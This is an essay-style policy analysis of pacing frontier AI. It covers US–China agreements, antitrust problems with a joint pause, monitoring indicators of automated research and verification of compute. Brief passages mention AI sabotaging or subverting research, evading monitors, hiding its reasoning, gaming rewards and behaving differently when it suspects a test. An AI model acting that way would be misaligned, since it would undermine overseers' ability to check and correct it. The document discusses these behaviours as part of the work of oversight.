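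The AI Futures Project presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Even in the scenario, the governments act only just in time, and in reality they might act too late. The group's newest forecast puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the deal in the scenario. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China refused a deal, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

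A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan assumed too much about politicians, most of whom treat AI and China as separate issues. The reader argued that a government that took superintelligence seriously would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands under a treaty. A takeover would change who negotiates, but not necessarily the case for a deal. It might make a deal easier to keep, since two governments would control the projects they were promising to restrain.

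Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty for a long prohibition, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The ban on research is necessary because better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with fewer chips, which are much harder for inspectors to find. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four and 140 in six.

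The British government has proposed a much looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these would limit how fast AI improves. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and an agreement to disclose incidents could give them some practice at trusting each other before they try a harder agreement.

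### Deterrence instead of agreement

States might also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state could start by spying on a rival and spoiling its training run with covert cyberattacks, then attack power plants or data centres if that failed.

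In the game, deterrence is a penalty the rival imposes. It doesn't need a court or trust, but it does need good intelligence. A state has to notice a dangerous project in time to stop it, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to do so. The state also has to recognise a harmless project, or it may attack a data centre over a false alarm. A project that is hard to sabotage, perhaps because its computers are scattered or well hidden, would weaken the threat.

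Deterrence and agreement can support each other. Under Plan A, the states make their computing hardware vulnerable to one another, so that each can destroy the other's if the deal collapses. This could make an agreement more stable, though a government that expected an attack might strike first. By November 2026 Hendrycks himself was asking for more than deterrence, and called for a pause in frontier training, according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

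### The cost of waiting

Delay is a personal matter for Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die every year, or around 0.7% of the world's population. In the most hopeful case, AI could prevent all of these deaths, so a one-year delay would lose that many lives. Even then, the delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point.

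That comparison exaggerates the harm of slowing down, because AI could not prevent every death at once and people could keep using existing models while frontier development slowed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that industries take decades to adopt new technology, much of the benefit of existing AI is still to come. In Plan A's economic model, average wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s despite the limits on AI. The figure is very speculative, but it shows that the economy could keep growing with slower frontier development.

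Progress could also jump when the limits end, leaving less time to react than steady progress would. Suppose a ban covers large training runs but not chip production, and the largest available cluster doubles every year. After three years, the first new run could use eight times the compute of the last run before the ban, and any better algorithms found in the meantime would add to the jump. Christiano's pause would also let chips accumulate, since it stops only algorithmic progress.

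Supporters of a pause reply that nobody proposes removing all limits in one day. A treaty could cover chips and research as well as training, and raise each limit gradually. This answers the objection if the agreement ends as planned, but not if it collapses. If a new government withdrew from a ten-year deal in the fourth year, developers could immediately use everything they had accumulated. This danger is smaller with pacing because the frontier keeps moving and the backlog stays smaller.

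*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argues that a pause is unlikely to last and would create destructive incentives in the meantime. It argues that letting a committee decide when AI may advance would be worse than letting developers compete, though it does not claim that racing is safe. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) finds it implausible that a halt would never end, as some people fear, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. She also thinks the downsides of regulating AI too heavily are tiny compared with those of regulating it too lightly.

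The history of other technologies makes her first claim less certain, since some countries have gone decades without building a nuclear power station. But a permanent halt would require nearly every government to keep refusing large economic and military gains, so an agreement is much more likely to end too early than to last forever.

### China and covert projects

Many people who accept the other arguments still fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it. The company attributes much of the democracies' current lead to computing hardware. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic in the US Senate, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

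The same evidence supports a slowdown of limited length. If chips determine the pace of progress and the United States keeps China from buying them, Chinese developers will catch up more slowly while American ones wait. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to allow such a slowdown, and finding better ways to check agreements between parties that distrust each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

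But no lead of this kind would last ten years. Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei follows from this. If alignment needs only an extra year or two, the United States might gain most of that through its lead and export controls. If it needs many years, the lead will run out and only a deal with China can provide the rest. Export controls might make such a deal harder, because China would see them as part of the race, or easier, because they would give the United States something to offer.

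Christiano argues that competition with China is a reason to slow down while developers cannot protect their models, because China can steal the results of racing ahead and advance too. An American developer that raced for a year and then had its weights stolen would have brought dangerous AI closer in both countries.

The fear of losing to China has little effect in the game. If a government considered defeat as bad as a disaster, the loser's payoff would fall from 1 to 0, but at p = 0.5 the trust it needs before it will pace would rise only from 67% to 71%. Its estimate of p matters far more, since at p = 0.3 it would race even against a rival it trusted completely. On these payoffs, a government could do more to secure a deal by convincing its rival that racing is dangerous than by promising to limit the harm to that rival if it loses.

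An international agreement also has to deal with secret projects, so its success depends heavily on whether inspectors could find them. The Toda Peace Institute objects that coordination among democracies alone is too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It wants the UN General Assembly to open a process on verification, based on decades of arms control between rivals, before the next major leap in capability. The process would include countries that have no frontier developers but would share the harm. If automated research is a year away, it would have to move unusually fast for the United Nations.

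### Who would control the brake

Anyone able to stop dangerous AI could misuse that power. At the panel where Hendrycks called for a pause, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That overstates what a short pause at the frontier would require, because a training run there uses tens of thousands of specialised chips in a few large buildings. The objection applies better to a ban lasting decades, because inspectors would have to look in more places as dangerous models came to need less hardware. A ban on research would also mean monitoring what scientists do and publish.

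The rules might also protect the companies that propose them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic is in the lead, that it was preparing to go public, and that every part of the plan would benefit it. A limit on progress tends to keep the leader ahead. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company without government backing. Banks, for example, tolerate resident supervisors because the law requires them to.

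These are good reasons for a government to set the limits instead of the companies, and Amodei now asks for a law. He wants a well-defined procedure for blocking a model, so that officials cannot do it arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland answers that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he still prefers a government's judgement to a company's. A fixed waiting period is harder to use against a company the government dislikes, because it leaves officials less discretion than a power to decide case by case which models are safe.

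Going ahead without an agreement to slow down also concentrates power. The AI Futures Project warns that even if a company aligned its AI, a tiny group of people could control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Plan A is meant to prevent this by bringing dozens of companies to the frontier together. But it would also spread dangerous abilities to more organisations, so it would need strict security and good defences against misuse.

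### The antitrust dispute

A joint slowdown by American companies might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without examining the reasons for it. A joint pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors promise not to develop or sell something.

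Felstead explains that a good safety reason might not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out, and would face triple damages if it lost. Features such as binding promises, checks and penalties make a pause work, but they are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

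Some ways of coordinating a pause carry less legal risk than others. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer would pause if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would then pause work on similar models. If each company decided for itself, there would be no agreement to prosecute, but also no assurance that the others would stop. If each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

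On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Six days later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the companies, claiming that this was an illegal agreement to slow down and would make their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence looks thin, since supporting a proposal in public is very different from promising competitors to carry it out. Even so, a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers more cautious.

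Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to allow them through a narrow antitrust exemption. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one "a ruse". When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

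Antitrust guidance from federal regulators would probably be enough to let companies share safety research, but not to let them agree to a binding pause. Federal regulators can promise not to sue, but Felstead points out that state attorneys general still could, and so could private plaintiffs. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private deal, but a much smaller one to a slowdown that Congress orders.

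### Promises so far

Companies and governments made several promises in 2026, but few of them limit the pace of AI.

| Who | Promise | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit outside evaluators with employee-like access | None directly |
| Anthropic | Try a 14-day wait before new models work on AI research | A few weeks, if it lasted throughout takeoff |
| Anthropic | Expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same | None until others act |
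| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Sign the White House accord on controls and auditing | None |

Anthropic's offer to pause comes closest to the strategy that works in the game, which is for each developer to slow down as long as it can see the others doing so. But Anthropic wrote only that it "expects" it would pause, and nobody has built the system of checks that the offer depends on. OpenAI had earlier promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

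The six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei signed but called it only a start. The accord mentions possible future laws. This is some change for the administration, which treated AI in 2025 as a race for global dominance, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

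Many of the companies' staff want governments to prepare for more than this. By the evening of 28 July, 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind had signed the employees' statement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). That was nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff but only about 2% of Google DeepMind's. The statement asks for an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, not for an immediate slowdown (Fortune, 2026). One policy expert who had talked to many signatories said they did not want a pause.

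The United States and China have not agreed to slow down. Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. The hotline would let one government ask the other about a suspicious training run before deciding whether to sabotage it, though it would not limit either side.

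## Checking what AI developers are doing

A developer that has promised to slow down can gain by cheating, so its rivals need a way to detect it. In the earlier game, when a race had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, a developer no longer gained by cheating once its rival had a two-in-three chance of noticing. Governments need much of the same information even without an agreement, because an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company while its products still looked ordinary.

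### Why outsiders could miss the start

Companies use their best models for their own research before they release them. Anthropic gave a rare view of this gap on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), presented data on the company's models. A Chinese article about the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives their scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scored 179.4, while internal models had scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products was therefore at least two months behind.

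A released model leaves plenty of evidence, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model produces none of this evidence while a company uses it only internally. The internal model may also be more dangerous than the version on sale. Companies often give their researchers a version that complies with any request, and an internal system may be able to change code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Regulators in other dangerous industries can inspect much earlier. Nuclear inspectors work inside power plants, and drug companies have to submit their trial plans before testing begins.

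Letting outsiders check a developer's work helps only partly if they can't publish what they find. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Fourteen indicators

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and independent researchers could track.

| Indicator | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
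| AI's scores on tests of AI research | Whether AI could do the work, and whether it is improving faster at capabilities or safety research |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result |
| Experiments in which AI has orders to sabotage research | How often the company's oversight would catch it |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much supervision the models need |
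| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Which teams AI helps most |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose what to research, train and release |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they still check AI's work |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | How many errors get past the reviewers |
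| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for supervision is growing |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing staff, and whether enough people remain to supervise it |
| Division of compute between activities | Whether the company is moving compute towards running AI workers |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour |
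| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much authority people have handed over |

Most of these indicators could mislead on their own. A company might employ fewer researchers because AI has replaced them or because the company is short of money. Chan and colleagues would worry more if two indicators moved together, for example if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work became more defective.

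The number of serious defects depends on the amount of work as well as the defect rate. If AI increases a company's output of code tenfold while the share with serious defects falls from 2% to 1%, the code is more reliable, but reviewers have five times as many serious defects to find.

Companies could fairly easily report staff numbers, spending and compute allocation. Tracking defects takes the most effort, because someone has to record which work came from AI and how closely people reviewed it. Some figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. But totals could hide a single company pulling far ahead of the others, so officials would still need to see each company's figures.

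In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to publish some figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. But until other developers use the same definitions, nobody can tell whether a difference between two companies' figures reflects a difference in what they are doing.

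### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compared the rules on internal use as they stood in January 2026. SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI, and the RAISE Act is New York's. The European Union's AI Act sets out developers' duties, and a code of practice gives more detail for companies that sign it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covers "extensive" use, without defining it | The same | Probably covers it once a company builds the model into a system for its own use |
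| Regular information | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | The same | A general safety framework, with detailed reports only for models on the market |
| New assessment after changes | The company sets the criteria | The same | After a material change, as judged by the company |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report throughout the model's life |

Because "extensive" is undefined, a company could argue that agents doing a tenth of its research are still an experiment. The European rules exempt systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models.

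All three sets of rules also work poorly for models that keep changing. Staff may retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or make several versions of it. Each change can look too small to report, although together the changes produce a much more capable system. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by almost 80% in the three months between state reports.

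Regulators have few ways to check what companies tell them. California and New York receive summaries but not the underlying test results. New York requires large developers to register every two years, so officials know whom to ask, but registration doesn't show which models a developer is running. California protects some employees who report dangers, but New York's law does not. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

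Later in 2026, Chan and colleagues found that reporting rules still either covered internal AI research inadequately or didn't specify which indicators to report. California and New York could add a few of the 14 indicators to the summaries they already collect every quarter. That might require changing the law but wouldn't require a new institution, so it is one of the few improvements that could be ready within months.

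### Auditors inside the company

Independent auditors could check whether these reports are true. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require outside tests before a company uses a model internally, or permanently place auditors inside some companies. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's proposed principles for a US law include both audits and resident evaluators. Anthropic says the evaluators it has promised to admit will come from several organisations. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track indicators like those the company has published.

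Checking AI developers wouldn't take many people. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about a dozen full-time staff. It would be harder to find a dozen people who understand frontier research and don't hope to work for one of the companies. Governments would also have to decide who sees the evidence. If a company can redact the public report, auditors should at least be able to give the full version to a regulator in confidence.

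### Checking a rival state

A government can order companies in its own country to admit auditors, but it can't order a rival state to do so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check both whether operators are using their declared compute as they claim and whether anyone is using compute without declaring it. The paper's proposals cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, but not smaller ones.

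Inspectors could start by counting AI chips. Sales records show roughly how many exist, and inspectors can compare this with the number in declared data centres. A shortfall may mean that someone has hidden chips, though it could also come from poor records or discarded hardware. The count would miss chips from a secret factory, and it wouldn't show how developers were using the known chips.

Small errors in counting chips become more serious as algorithms improve. Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips and inspectors account for 99% of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough for one project like the one in the earlier example. Two years later, such a project would need only about 11,000 chips, so the missing chips could supply nine.

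Data centres big enough for frontier training are hard to conceal because they use so much electricity. Satellite images can help find them, although Baker and colleagues regard images as a supplement to stronger methods. At a known site, inspectors can use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then compare it with the jobs the operator declared. If the chips did 1,000 units of work and the declared jobs account for only 900, the operator has to explain the other 100. But in a centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error in the estimate could hide a project using 5,000 of them continuously.

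Inspectors could learn more by tapping the network that connects the chips. Training runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, and a device on the network could record that traffic and check whether it fits the declared work. Engineers could add some taps and sensors to existing hardware, but the strongest taps would need redesigned equipment around the chips. Each state would also want to examine the devices first, in case the other was using them to steal its models.

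Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random, rerun them on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and compare the results. If the developer has falsified 1% of the intervals, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. With the right safeguards, the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched, so the model would stay secret. However, someone might design code or data to pass the check while doing forbidden work, and researchers still need good ways to detect this.

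Features built into the chips could eventually give the most precise information, by recording what each chip runs. Some AI chips already have related features for computer security. But a state would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and it might have to replace older chips that weren't secure. Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles every year, and from some date every new chip can reliably report what it runs. Three years later, the older chips would make up only an eighth of the stock, but there would be as many of them as before, and better algorithms would have made each one more useful to anyone cheating.

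Inspectors need to visit sites to install devices, look for undeclared chips and check the equipment for tampering. They can find a hidden cable or a room missing from the plans, but only in buildings the host lets them enter. If visits are only occasional, the host also has time to move things between them, so inspectors would need seals, sensors or colleagues who stay at the site.

Whistle-blowers can reveal projects in places that inspectors don't know about. Suppose each person who knows of a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is 99% if 500 people know, but only 18% if 20 people know. Automating AI research would weaken this check, because a project in which AI does most of the work needs fewer people. A state can also pick loyal staff or threaten anyone who might talk.

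Inspectors can interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts, but staff may lie without being caught. A list of proposed further work on the AI Futures Project's scenario, also titled *Plan A*, includes speeding up research on lie detectors and on audits that preserve privacy. Better lie detectors would help inspectors, but a dictatorship could also use them on its opponents.

Intelligence agencies can look for cheating without a rival's permission. But other countries may be unable to confirm the agencies' claims, and spying could damage the trust that an agreement needs.

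The times in the table are rough guesses, based on Baker and colleagues' account of what is ready and what still needs research. The technical methods could take much longer if the research goes badly.

| Method | What is still missing | Rough time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Reliable sales records and access to sites | 1 to 2 years |
| Power sensors and network taps | Devices both sides trust, and ways to interpret the data | 2 to 4 years |
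| Repeating declared work | Secure shared clusters, and tests for code that fools the check | 2 to 4 years |
| Features in chips | Secure designs, adoption by chipmakers and replacement of old chips | 4 years or more |
| Inspections | Agreed rights of entry and trained staff | 1 to 2 years |
| Interviews and whistle-blower programmes | Legal protection and safe ways to report | Several months |
| Intelligence | Specialists in AI | Already in use |

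If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, states will have to rely mostly on people and spies. That might be enough to deter some cheating. Three independent methods that each had a 31% chance of detecting it would together have a 67% chance, which is the level required in the game. But the methods may not be independent, since a state that can silence whistle-blowers can probably also coach its staff for interviews.

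Limiting what the hardware can do would also reduce the burden on inspectors. The *Plan A* list recommends building the capacity to convert data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them. Parts of this work have begun. Converting data centres would leave inspectors with fewer possible training sites to watch, but a developer could still run large numbers of AI researchers in a converted centre and train the models they designed at another site.

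### Why compute limits wear out

Legislators often use compute to decide which models to regulate, because operations are easier to count than dangerous abilities. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take

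C / g^t

after t years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations today. The last row shows what would happen if sixfold yearly progress became twice as fast.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed in 1 year | In 2 years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
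| 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 months |

A fixed compute threshold can still catch the largest new models, because developers use more compute to train them. But as training becomes more efficient, the threshold gradually stops catching models with abilities that were once limited to the frontier. A dangerous ability is no safer when it takes less compute to produce, so the threshold has to fall.

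Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that 10^26 is already too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than this to train, including some that set performance records. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

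Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at around 10^27 operations. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its own models were below a tenth of that. Legislators could address much of Sacks's objection by exempting small companies. But if progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold gains only about 15 months.

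The disclosure also matters for treaties. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Plan A allows developers to publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs much less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long.

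Vladimir Nesov replies that the disclosure covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that newer methods could reduce this to about 10^26. If these guesses are right, a secret project would still need a lot of hardware to match that model. Inspectors might therefore have more time than the headline suggests, but they would still have to search for smaller clusters every year.

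Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data, as well as for the final training run. Lifland favours a cap on all the compute a company uses for research, which would therefore probably remain useful for longer than a threshold for single training runs. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

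### Measuring capabilities directly

Governments could instead set limits on what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test, similar to Active Site's trial with novices, whose tasks simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Such a test measures the danger much more directly than compute does, but it requires volunteers and covers only one kind of attack.

A combined index covers more abilities but is harder to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's. Ten points near the top of a scale may represent a much larger improvement than ten near the bottom. The measured speed-up also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have started. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic's index showed a 1.9-fold speed-up if the trend began with Claude Opus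 4.5, but 4.3-fold if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. A legal limit on the rate of progress could therefore depend on which model the regulator counted from.

On 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pre-training loss until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. It summarises broad ability in one number, it doesn't reach a maximum score as ordinary tests do, and a developer can measure it before the riskier stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though this helped competitors.

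Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's figures and explaining that loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

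Developers could also make their models' loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

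Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can train a model to get high scores by any means. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pre-training misbehaved less in an automated audit. This is weak evidence, because the model with the best result was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead about stronger pre-training, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

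Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss as part of a broader agreement. But they think it might come too late to prevent a superhuman AI researcher, because existing models may have enough pre-training for post-training alone to produce one. Progress could also jump when the limit ended, as it could after a pause, unless the rules covered research on algorithms too.

Kaplan would use loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much research AI does. This is probably the best of these options, because a developer would find it harder to manipulate all the measures at once. Compute would still help inspectors find the large projects they need to test. Outside evaluators would need access to unreleased models for the tests to give warning in time. METR's assessment took eleven weeks.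 One that long would fit into the 90-day wait that Amodei proposed, but not into the 14 days that Anthropic has agreed to try.

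## Laws and defences that must be ready beforehand

An evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous can only raise the alarm. The response depends on laws, stockpiles and procedures that already exist, and most of these take far longer to put in place than a waiting period of 14 or 90 days. The table compares six of them, with rough time estimates based partly on the cases in the last column.

| Protection | Preparation time | How far AI could shorten it | Who must act | Real case |
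|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 3 to 7 years until companies have to comply | Slightly, by speeding up drafting | Legislatures and regulators | The EU's duties for high-risk AI begin over 6 years after the first proposal |
| Emergency powers | 1 to 2 years to pass and rehearse, then days to use | Slightly | Legislatures, ministers and data-centre operators | England's 2020 lockdown used powers from 2008 |
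| Vaccines | 4 to 12 months after an outbreak begins | A lot for design, much less for trials and manufacture | Health agencies, regulators and manufacturers | Moderna's COVID vaccine took days to design and 11 months to reach the public |
| Protective equipment | 1 to 3 years to fill a national stockpile | Hardly at all | Governments and employers | Hospitals ran short of masks in 2020 |
| Software patching | Hours to write a fix, days to months to install it | A lot for writing, less for installing | Software makers and everyone who runs their software | Linux developers fixed over 1,000 flaws in a month |
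| Limits on government use of AI | 2 to 4 years | A lot for audits, slightly for political agreement | Legislatures, courts, purchasing offices and AI developers | The EU's bans on some police and government uses took almost 4 years |

### Laws in Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to begin. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

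The first of these dates is more than six and a half years after the proposal. Most of that time goes on negotiating, writing standards and letting companies prepare. If drafting took a tenth of the time and AI could do it instantly, the law would still take about six years.

The postponement is defensible, because without standards companies would have had to guess what the law required. The delay also removes little direct protection against extreme risks, since these duties cover particular uses of AI, and other parts of the Act cover the most capable models. But preparation includes writing the standards and training the officials as well as passing the law.

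The amendment itself took only about eight months. A legislature that wants to react quickly may therefore do better to pass a basic law early and amend it later than to wait until it knows exactly what to write.

Britain has chosen to wait before legislating on AI. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain hopes to agree on these principles, called the Manchester Compact, with other countries in 2027. Most frontier developers are American, so a British law would have limited influence on how they train their models. A bill written now might also conflict with what other countries later agree.

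But if drafting starts only when the negotiations end, Britain will have no head start. Its Online Safety Act, which regulates social media, took almost four years to go from a draft bill to the first main duties. An AI bill that began in early 2028 and took as long would not bind companies until late 2031. Civil servants could draft the bill during the negotiations, leaving open the parts that depend on the outcome, without committing ministers to anything.

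### Powers that wait for evidence

A legislature can also give ministers a power in advance that they may use only when certain evidence appears. England's first COVID lockdown worked roughly like this. The government announced it on 23 March 2020, and the rules took legal effect three days later because ministers could use powers that Parliament had added to a public health law in 2008.

A similar law for AI would have to define the evidence, name the people who judge it and list what the government may then do. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could require safety measures before a company continues its work, limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or make companies move automated research onto isolated networks. They also want governments to work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular AI research jobs. This requires engineering as well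 as legal preparation, because an operator would have to identify those jobs and stop them without cutting off, for example, a hospital that used the same data centre.

A trigger sensitive enough to work in time will sometimes go off by mistake. Suppose officials check an indicator every month, and it gives a false alarm 2% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in five years is

1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70%.

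If the law required two independent indicators to agree, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 2%. But if each indicator detects a real acceleration 90% of the time, both detect it only 81% of the time. The law could let officials send in inspectors when one indicator is triggered, and halt research only when both are.

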